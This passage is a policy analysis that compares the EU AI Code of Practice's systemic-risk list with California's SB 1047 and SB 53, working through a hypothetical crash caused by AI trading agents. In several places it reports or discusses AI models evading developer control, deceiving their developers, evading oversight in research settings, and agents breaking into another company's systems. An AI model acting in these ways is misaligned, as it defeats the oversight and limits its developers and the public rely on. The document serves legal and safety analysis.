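The developer should have put the crash on its list at the first step, because it is a risk to society as a whole and economic security is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. The final text omits the March draft's mention of financial stability, which would have been a clearer prompt. But a web search or literature review, two of the methods suggested in Measure 3.1, would probably have turned up the Bank of England's warning. The developer could properly leave the crash off its list only if a reasonable search had not revealed it. The fact that other people build the trading agents would not justify leaving it off,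 since signatories accept that they should consider software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model.

Much of the second step would also support keeping the crash. Several of the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 are present, including the ability to operate autonomously and use tools, the number of users, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. Hacker and colleagues had criticised EU law for missing the dangers of many interacting agents, and the chapter names such interactions, but only as a source of risk. At least four of the six contributing characteristics in Appendix 1.2.2 also fit. The danger grows with the model's reach, can occur within an hour and sets off a chain reaction, and a single ambiguous report can trigger it.

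Two of the essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1 are easy to establish, because a crash of this size would have a significant impact on the EU market and the harm would spread from the model to the agents and then to investors. It is harder to establish that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because lawyers can read that condition narrowly or broadly.

The final text gives some support to the narrow reading. Appendix 1.2.2 treats a risk's increase with a model's capabilities as only a contributing characteristic, which suggests that a risk needs something more to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs also urged the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

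A developer could therefore properly drop the crash at the third step, but it would need an argument specific to this danger, such as that much simpler trading programs can cause the same cascade.

The developer also could not properly exclude the crash by arguing that few firms use such agents today, because signatories have recognised that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks. Nor could the developer exclude it just because nobody had a good test for it, since the final chapter, like the December draft, invokes the precautionary principle.

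If the developer kept the crash as a risk, it would have to write a scenario and test the model. It could run thousands of copies of the model in an artificial market, since simulations are among the methods that Measure 3.2 suggests. Capability tiers would suit this risk poorly, because the danger depends on how many agents trade and how similarly they react. The developer could instead set a limit on the share of simulated agents that sell on the same news. If the result stayed below that limit with a reasonable safety margin, the developer could properly release the model. It should not choose a criterion so vague that no result could fail it, because that would amount to dropping the risk at the last step.

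Even a proper decision to drop the crash would not be final. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report on the model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, such as after a material change in how people use the model. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. In the invented case, the agents spread over a year, so the developer would probably have had to reconsider the danger before the crash.

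### Will the named risks absorb most of the effort?

Developers will probably stop at the four specified risks. They must treat those four as systemic, but each further risk they identify adds work. It needs a scenario, a method of testing, people who know the subject, an acceptance criterion and usually an outside evaluator. The chapter suggests that evaluation teams should have at least 20 business days for most risks. A company in a hurry to release a model therefore has a strong reason to decide that no other risk is systemic.

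A developer also has more help with dangers that other people already study. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a sample safety framework drawn mainly from the EU chapter. The framework's hypothetical developer aims to address "potential catastrophic risks". METR specialises in such risks, so the example is weak evidence of how real developers behave, but a company that started from this template would probably adopt its emphasis.

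Some concentration on the four specified risks is desirable anyway. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A developer that has not yet done this testing shouldn't start with an elaborate search for other risks, such as a simulation of the stock market. The objection to the chapter is serious only if the four specified risks leave developers almost no time to look for others.

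Defenders of the chapter can correctly reply that, as drafted, the search binds signatories as much as the list does. The March draft left it unclear whether the search for additional risks was compulsory, but in the final text signatories "will identify" both kinds of risk. A company that tests only for the four listed risks and skips the search has not followed the code, so it can't rely on the code to show that it complied with Article 55.

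The AI Office can also review the search. Under Measure 7.3, the report it receives on each model must describe how the developer looked for risks of the five broad types. Under Measure 10.1, the developer must keep track of its key decisions and provide the information on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

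It is less certain how well such a review would work, because the chapter does not expressly require a developer to list the risks that it considered and rejected. A developer could describe a respectable process, conclude that only the four specified risks are systemic, and leave the AI Office to identify any missing risk itself or request the developer's records. The chairs and vice-chairs worried about the AI Office's capacity for this kind of work. They wrote that nobody there had the job of monitoring developments at the frontier, and they supported expanding its safety unit to 100 staff.

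The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety requests concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, all of which come after deciding which risks to assess.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to a developer's documents isn't enough. Developers also judge what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and she thinks the law doesn't compel them to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Measure 10.1 weakens her objection for signatories, because the AI Office can ask about their key decisions. The public can't ask, and signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports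 only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A list of rejected risks, with a sentence or two explaining each, would take a developer very little work and make the search for other risks much easier to check.

### What a signature is worth

The Act attaches a presumption of conformity to European harmonised standards. CSET nonetheless describes the code as offering a "presumption of conformity", and the law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), writes of a presumption of compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says more cautiously that signatories "can show they comply" by adhering to the code. Under the code, the developer still has to show that it has kept its commitments.

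The difference may be small in practice. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government objected that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

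Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's list of September 2026 contains 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter wouldn't apply to them.

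Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either. Developers that don't sign still have the open-ended duty in Article 55. They have no agreed list of four risks, but would find it very hard to defend an assessment that ignored biological weapons. CSET expects the code to indicate how much depth and rigour regulators will want from companies that use other methods, and UGGC Avocats note that the Commission has announced stricter controls for these companies. A company that refuses to sign therefore gains some freedom over how it assesses risks, but probably not much over which risks it assesses.

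The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. They based this on the Act's definition of systemic risk, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to give developers a quick way to contest the presumption that a model above it carries systemic risk.

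The number of models covered matters more for the search for other risks than for the list. The AI Office could read 15 accounts of how developers looked for unlisted risks, compare them and ask why one company noticed a danger that the others missed. With hundreds of models, it would probably have to rely on simpler checks, the simplest being whether a developer has covered the four specified risks. Many of the additional models would also be well behind the frontier, so their developers could often argue that any further risk was not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

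### Guidance up to December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have changed the chapter's text since July 2025. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. The Digital Omnibus, a package of AI Act amendments in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

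The AI Office has instead clarified parts of the chapter. On 17 July 2026, the taskforce of signatories that it chairs discussed monitoring models after release. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, according to the AI Office, evidence of how people use a model can be used to assess systemic risk. In the market crash, such evidence could have alerted the developer to the growing number of trading agents. The AI Office also restricted "marginal risk" clauses, under which a developer judges its model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. It would accept them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

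In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how companies should divide responsibility for managing risks among their directors, managers and auditors. The AI Office has also published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Its *Call for participants* sought expert advice on embedded evaluations. This work may improve how developers assess the risks they have identified, but it leaves open how thoroughly they must search under Measure 2.1 and how narrowly they may read the word "specific".

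When enforcement began in August 2026, Help Net Security reported that the Commission had named five examples of large-scale harm that the most advanced developers must address: the four specified risks, plus threats to fundamental rights. A press statement can't add a fifth item to Appendix 1.4, but a signatory that left fundamental rights out of its search for other risks would now find it hard to claim that it didn't know the Commission expected them to be included.

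## California's closed list of catastrophic risks, 2024 to 2025

Around the time the EU's experts were writing their code, California's legislature passed two bills on advanced AI models, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. It included a residual clause for unnamed harms. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses a closed list instead. Legislators elsewhere have since copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

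### The residual clause in SB 1047

An early version of SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, ended its list of harms with a residual clause covering "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". The clause was still there in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Legislators reworded the named harms but kept the clause, which is the last of four items in the definition of "critical harm" in the later text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

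Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a developer also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A developer that misjudged a danger the bill didn't name could therefore have broken the law by releasing its model. The Assembly committee defended the ban by saying it would apply only in extreme cases, with mass casualties or massive economic damage. That defense addresses how severe a harm must be, but not which kinds of extreme harm a developer should look for.

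In the comments under *Guide to SB 1047*, one commenter was confident that courts would apply the law as written and offered to bet on it. Another replied with the fear that courts would stretch the clause. The first commenter's confidence is more reasonable for the three named harms than for the fourth item.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Two analyses titled *SB 53* (2025), one by the same committee in July and another from September, show how the new bill changed over the summer. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 as it stood before the July hearing and as Newsom signed it.

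| | SB 1047 | SB 53, early July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting lost equity value |
| Time span | Not limited to one incident | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
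| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Same as July |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out attacks on critical infrastructure, or giving precise instructions for them | Carrying out or assisting in any cyberattack | Carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | With limited human oversight, any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | With limited human intervention, extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | With no meaningful human oversight, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
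| Loss of control | Not named | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same as July |
| Unnamed harms | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None |

SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in some respects. It names loss of control, which SB 1047 did not, and the July amendments halved the number of people who must be at risk. Most of the other changes made it narrower.

The change to cyberattacks may be the largest. Suppose a criminal gang asks a model how to break into the software that runs a power grid, receives precise instructions and carries out the attack itself. SB 1047 would have covered this, and so would the July version of SB 53. The signed act probably does not, because people directed the attack and the act omits the word "assisting" shown in the third column. The EU code covers such help because its definition of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for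 attackers. The legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", which suggests a broader concern, but a finding can't easily override the definition.

The July version also had a separate term, "dangerous capability", for the four kinds of conduct in the table. The amendments the committee proposed that month would have required developers to publish the thresholds they used to decide whether a model had such a capability, and to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one. A model that could assist in a cyberattack had a dangerous capability even if nobody expected $1 billion in damage. In September the drafters merged this term into "catastrophic risk". Developers now have to assess a capability only if it could lead to harm above the severity threshold, so the public may learn less about dangers that are still growing.

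According to the September analysis, the drafters narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The analysis doesn't say who asked for which change. The business groups whose letter it quotes complained about penalties, trade secrets and the focus on large companies, but not about the list of risks, perhaps because it was already short.

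### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A danger must meet every part of a long definition, which AGORA reproduces. It must first be a "foreseeable and material risk". "Foreseeable" means that developers can't ignore a listed danger merely because they never thought of it. The act doesn't define "material", and it is unclear how the word applies to very unlikely disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, but a developer could argue that such a small chance is not material.

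The developer's development, storage, use or release of the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but the model need not be the main cause. For example, a terrorist who makes a nerve agent with a model's help is more to blame than the model's developer, but that help could still be a material contribution.

The harm must also either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses of tangible or intangible property. The two thresholds apply separately, so an accident that could kill 40 people and destroy $900 million in property meets neither, although most people would call it a catastrophe.

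All of this must arise from a "single incident", another term the act leaves undefined. During that incident the model must do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
2. with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

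The third item, evading control, is the broadest because it requires no crime and the act doesn't define control. The second is narrower than it looks. Arson, for example, is a serious felony in California but not one of the four named crimes, so a model that burned down empty warehouses would be covered only if it had also evaded control.

Harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks in the EU code, is not on California's list. "Theft by false pretense" covers a model that cheats people out of their money, but not one that systematically deceives voters. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the act as aimed more at catastrophe than at immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. A developer that signed the EU code must still assess manipulation, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish the results.

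The act excludes lawful activity by the federal government, the lost value of shares or other equity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This last exclusion applies if a model repeats a page from a textbook, but probably not if it combines scattered facts from fifty papers into a working plan. Nor does it apply just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

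### Which duties depend on the definition

Most of a large developer's duties under SB 53 concern only catastrophic risks. Its safety framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose such risks, what it does to reduce them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models. The developer must summarise its assessments of these risks when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Every frontier developer, large or small, must avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

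The duty to report critical safety incidents is slightly wider. Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. They are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The other two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, which count if they lead to a death or injury. A developer may therefore have to report an accident too small to fall under its duty to assess risks beforehand.

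Some duties don't depend on the definition. For example, a developer must publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, no matter how harmless the model is.

### The market crash in California

The developer in the hypothetical market crash is large enough that all of SB 53's duties apply to it. The danger was probably foreseeable, given the Bank of England's warnings. It is less clear that the risk was material, because language models were less prone to runs than other AI agents in the European Central Bank's simulations.

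After the crash, it would be easy to show that the model materially contributed. Agents with similar software but a different model did not sell together, which suggests that this model was the common cause. For the same reason, the exclusion for harm caused in combination with other software would not help the developer.

Share values fell by hundreds of billions of dollars, but the exclusion for equity removes that loss. Brokers' clients also lost $3 billion in cash. Cash in an account is property, and its loss is not a loss in the value of equity, even if falling share prices led to it. The crash therefore exceeds the $1 billion threshold, but only because the brokers failed while holding their clients' money. It was also probably a single incident, since the agents reacted to the same report within an hour, though a developer could argue that thousands of independent agents caused thousands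 of separate incidents.

The crash falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it involved none of the conduct the act lists. Nobody made a weapon. The agents may have acted with no meaningful human oversight, since they placed their orders without asking anyone, but selling shares is neither a cyberattack nor one of the four named crimes. They did not evade control either, because they followed their owners' instructions and the owners could have switched them off. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes, but no court could read a lawful sale as theft. The developer therefore had no duty under the act to assess this danger, whatever the size of the clients' losses.

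The equity exclusion therefore does not change the result. It would matter if a model stole shares or hacked a stock exchange, because the developer would have to separate the property lost from the fall in share prices.

The regulator would have had a real argument under SB 1047. The agents committed no crime, so the first three harms don't fit, but the residual clause might. The cash losses alone were six times the bill's $500 million threshold, and the bill had no exclusion for equity. The developer would reply that the clause covers only harms to "public safety and security", and that a financial loss harms neither. It could add that the bill mentions "economic security" separately in its definition of critical infrastructure, so legislators knew how to include the economy. The attorney general could answer that "security" on its own is broad enough, and that the clause requires comparable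 severity, not a similar kind of harm. The developer perhaps has the slightly better argument, but a careful company would not have wanted to rely on it, because the penalties for losing could include a ban on its product.

Under the EU code, by contrast, the developer should have listed the crash as a potential risk. It could have dropped the crash from the list only by arguing that it was not a systemic risk, and the most plausible argument would have been that it was not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

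### Why the list is short

Newsom's veto message, which the September analysis quotes at length, gives little support for removing the residual clause. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection concerns the list of harms. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", which favours dangers that researchers have already studied, but he also wanted the law to keep pace with the technology, which a closed list does badly.

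After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published it in June 2025 and advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee used this test to justify SB 53's list. It argued that a search engine can lead someone to the names of deadly pathogens, but an advanced model can combine the information and guide that person through making one. It cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtained detailed protocols. The exercise is decent evidence that chatbots can assemble such information, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow the protocols in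 a laboratory. The committee itself wrote that models could enable untrained people to create such weapons "at least in theory".

The marginal-risk test supports the items on the list, but it doesn't explain why other risks were left out. A few pages before the definition, the committee described chatbots that persuade people better than humans do, and a secret experiment in which bots posing as people tried to change Reddit users' opinions. Search engines don't persuade people in these ways. The committee also warned that reliance on a few models could make finance and healthcare vulnerable to systemic failure, a risk similar to the hypothetical crash.

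The strength of the evidence does not explain the choice either. The committee wrote that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations had already affected the real world, but that loss of control was less established. Its examples of models evading oversight came from research settings. If legislators had ranked risks only by evidence, they would probably have listed bias before loss of control.

Severity is a better explanation. In July the committee wrote that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". A stolen election may severely damage a democracy without killing anyone or destroying property, so it wouldn't count even if manipulation were on the list. But severity can't explain why the list excludes a crash that costs people $3 billion in cash.

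Anthropic, which supported the bill, made the most practical argument. It wrote in its letter that the act would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would prevent competition from pushing them to cut back on safety and disclosure. A duty that developers already know how to perform is easier for them to comply with and for outsiders to check. This argument is convincing but incomplete. It also means that the list follows the concerns that companies had already chosen, which is what Hugging Face disliked about the first draft of the EU code. A developer that already publishes such assessments also gives up little by supporting a law that requires them.

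Politics probably mattered as well. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, though he had not needed a narrow one to win over the Senate, which passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* calls the result "a pretty great step" and expresses hope that later legislation will build on it.

Legal certainty is usually the main argument for a closed list, but it is a weaker argument for SB 53 than it would have been for SB 1047. A mistake about an unnamed harm could have led to an illegal release under SB 1047. Under SB 53, it would mostly mean an incomplete document, with a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and the act already protects reasonable statements made in good faith. California left the residual clause out of SB 53, even though it would have burdened developers less there than in SB 1047.

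The working group had also advised legislators to make sure they could change the measures that decide which models a law covers. SB 53 partly follows this advice with a yearly review, which does not cover the list of risks. In September, however, the drafters replaced the attorney general's power to update the definition of a large developer with only recommendations to the legislature.

### Whistleblowers and harms that build up

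A narrow definition also affects employees who want to report a danger. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk from their employer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The July version required only that the activities pose a catastrophic risk. To be protected now, an engineer must have reason to believe that the danger involves listed conduct, could exceed the severity threshold in a single incident, and threatens public health or safety. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks poses a catastrophic risk, but the theft alone probably would not endanger public health or safety.

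The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The drafters removed contractors in September, so these provisions do not protect an outside tester who finds something alarming. The working group had suggested that legislators consider covering a broader range of activities, because a company can do something clearly risky without breaking any law.

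SB 53's whistleblower protection is in some respects wider than the rest of the act. The whistleblower definition, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to any "foundation model", so a frontier developer's smaller models count too. An employee can also report a violation of the act itself, such as a failure to follow the published framework, without proving a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report violations of other laws. The business groups thought existing law was sufficient and complained that "specific and substantial danger" was subjective. But the whistleblower protections depend mostly on someone having broken a rule. An engineer who warned the attorney general about the trading agents would probably have no protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5, because the danger was unlisted and everyone involved was obeying the law.

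A second criticism is that the act may not cover harm that accumulates over many smaller events. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, runs a fraud that takes $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year. The total is $2 billion, and theft is on the list, but the developer could argue that no single incident exceeded $1 billion. The attorney general might reply that one automated campaign is one incident, and could cite the instruction to interpret the act liberally. This dispute would be unlikely to arise under the July wording, because the fraud would be a "scheme, or course of conduct". SB 1047 did not require a single incident either.

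Uuk and colleagues found that large-scale harms from AI typically build up gradually, so SB 53's requirement of a single incident may exclude much of what their literature review covered. The working group compared AI developers with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and with energy companies whose internal research predicted severe long-term damage. Both industries caused harm over decades, so a transparency law with SB 53's definition would not have covered the harm that made transparency necessary.

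Defenders can reply that other laws cover diffuse harms. SB 53 provides that its duties are additional to those under existing law, and fraud, discrimination and the misuse of personal data are already illegal. The act also blocks new local rules only where they concern frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, so it doesn't stop a city from regulating an unlisted danger. This reply is good for bias in hiring, because an applicant can sue the employer. It is weaker for the fraud, because the criminal may be abroad and only the developer could have tested the model in advance. It hardly applies to the market crash, because financial regulators supervise brokers and exchanges, and a law that governs each trader separately doesn't require the developer to find out whether thousands of agents built on its model will sell at once.

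Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" would cover the fraud with little loss of legal certainty, since developers would still work from the same short list. It would not cover the crash, because the agents' conduct would still not be on that list.

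## What developers assessed and regulators could check, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53. They chose most of their risk domains voluntarily, so comparing those domains with the legal lists gives some idea of what the law added.

### The companies' lists beside the legal ones

The table uses versions the companies published in 2025. "Under study" means that a company investigates a risk but has not set a level at which it must act.

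| Domain | EU code | SB 53 | OpenAI, April | Anthropic, May | Google DeepMind, September | Meta, February | xAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Named | Named | Chemical and biological; the rest under study | Covered | Covered | Chemical and biological | Mainly chemical and biological |
| Cyber offence | Named | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Covered | Under study | Covered | Covered | Covered |
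| Loss of control | Named | Named, as evading control | Under study | Mostly through automated AI research | Covered, partly as an experiment | Not covered | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of control | Not named | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Named | Not named | Removed | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Companies have since revised such documents. OpenAI, for example, is rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The table therefore shows what the companies covered while the two legal lists were being developed, which may differ from what they covered at the end of 2026.

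Every domain in the table falls within the EU's four specified risks, but SB 53 omits two of the domains, automated AI research and manipulation. SB 53 may still have broadened some companies' formal commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 that covers cyberattacks and loss of control as well as CBRN, although its main policy had set no threshold for cyberattacks.

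OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk category, and in 2024 it was the only category in which the company rated GPT-4o above low risk. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. It now tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, and decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

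The law can't explain this change, because SB 53 did not yet exist in its final form and the EU's experts had included manipulation among the mandatory risks in every draft of the code. OpenAI signed the code a few months later, so it must still assess manipulation in Europe. But California can hold a company only to the framework it publishes, and OpenAI now promises less in its framework. The gap also matters for fundamental rights, because Hacker and colleagues note that manipulation is the only one of the four specified risks that touches on them.

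In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This came about two months after the final code, which Google had signed, and the wording resembles the code's. However, Google DeepMind presented the threshold as a product of its own manipulation research, which it had been publishing since at least 2024. xAI had accepted the same safety chapter, yet the framework it issued in August had no manipulation domain. The code probably gave Google DeepMind an extra reason to add the threshold, but the evidence is mostly timing.

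### Has the search for other risks found anything?

The EU code also requires signatories to search for risks beyond the four it lists. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the four as a "mandatory floor", so an effective search should sometimes identify a fifth. We know of no clear case in which a developer has publicly said that its search led it to treat another risk as systemic.

The table is weak evidence that the search for further risks has failed, because three of the five frameworks predate the final code. Developers also test for some unlisted harms. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) reviewed company documents in *Bench-2-CoP* and found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used BBQ, a set of questions that reveals social stereotypes in a model's answers. But BBQ dates from 2022, well before the code, and a score on it doesn't show that a company searched for further risks or considered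 discrimination a systemic risk.

The August 2025 version of METR's sample framework for developers suggested several further risks to review, including economic security and the concentration of power. Under the template, developers would also explain in their public model cards which risks they had considered and why they had included or excluded each one. If developers did this, outsiders could check their search for risks fairly easily.

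The November version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is also meant to satisfy SB 53. It kept the code's five broad types of risk but dropped those examples. A developer that copied it would lose the mention of economic security, the example most likely to make it consider the invented market crash. Both versions set detailed thresholds only for domains among the four, although METR notes that a real framework should cover every risk the developer selects.

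According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories send the AI Office their model reports and unredacted frameworks. The public sees at most summaries. People outside the companies and the AI Office therefore cannot know whether any signatory has identified a fifth risk, which risks it considered and rejected, or whether its reasons were good. They also cannot tell whether companies search carefully for other risks or repeat the same text in each report.

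### Do the available tests fit the risks?

Listing a risk in law achieves little if nobody can test for it. Developers often report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Prandi and colleagues asked how much of the EU code the best-known benchmarks cover.

The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks that these companies used and that seemed relevant to the code. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which brought the total to 194,955 questions. They sorted each question by which of 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do) it tested. The final code lists one more of each.

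There were too many questions to sort by hand, so the researchers used a language model. To choose one, they compared three models with expert labels on a sample of 597 questions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These are good results, since kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods, 31.2 percent unreliable performance and 17.2 percent discriminatory bias. The shares total more than 100 percent because a question can test several things. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. None tested collusion or poor coordination between AI systems either, so the developer in the market crash could not have learned from these benchmarks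 how thousands of copies behave together.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the results under the four specified risks, judging for themselves which capabilities and propensities contribute to each. The last column shows the number of questions on the capability closest to each risk.

| Specified risk | Share of all questions | Questions on the closest capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
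| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN knowledge and reasoning) |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber skills) |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high because the researchers counted questions about false statements and bias towards it. A model can get a history question wrong without manipulating anyone. Only about one question in 300 directly tested manipulation, persuasion or deception, so coverage was poor for all four risks.

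The choice of benchmarks explains some of the gap. The researchers' review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a biosecurity test called SecureBio, but they did not include it in the six benchmarks they analysed. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The count of 115,700 MMLU questions appears to include roughly 100,000 practice questions supplied for training models, while the test that companies report has about 14,000. This distorts the overall percentages but does not affect the zeros.

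The study also omits the specialised and often confidential tests that companies run with outside evaluators. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that such tests aren't part of any standard public system of accountability. Their reply is fair if we want to know what outsiders could check in 2025. But because the study omits these tests, we can't conclude from it that developers had failed to test for weapons or loss of control.

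### Comparing one developer with another

A year later, in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) showed that outsiders could do better by choosing tests more deliberately. They selected 19 public benchmarks that they thought gave the clearest evidence on the four specified risks, and ran 1,188 questions and tasks from them on 18 models.

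The researchers did not count the original versions of public questions, because models may have seen them during training. They reworded each question in four ways that should preserve the harmful request, then placed it in an invented work situation with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to complete the task. On a 100-point scale where higher scores mean safer behaviour, Anthropic's models scored highest at 73.5 and Mistral's lowest at 17.9. Seven of the nine developers scored worst on harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't list and only one of the five frameworks in the table above covered. The manipulation result is also the least reliable, because a human checker found that rewording changed the underlying harm most often in that domain.

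The ranking depends on several choices. Scoring each question by the model's worst response instead of its average lowers scores by 14 to 37 points and can change the order of the models. Readers of the dashboard can also decide how much to penalise a model for being capable. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk, and that coverage of the risks is uneven. In a survey of 21 users, only 10 said they understood what the scores do not represent.

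Still, this is the best evidence so far that a common list helps people compare AI developers. Because the code already specified four domains, an outside group could rate 18 models on one scale without asking the companies for anything. It could not have done the same for risks that each company finds and names for itself.

Companies' own results are much harder to compare, even within a listed domain. Martino Lena gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals of dangerous tasks as successes, assuming the model could have completed them. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30, OpenAI's method gives a capability score of 70, while a company that counts refusals as failures would report 40. OpenAI's method is more cautious, but a reader who saw only the two scores would think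 OpenAI's model was far more dangerous.

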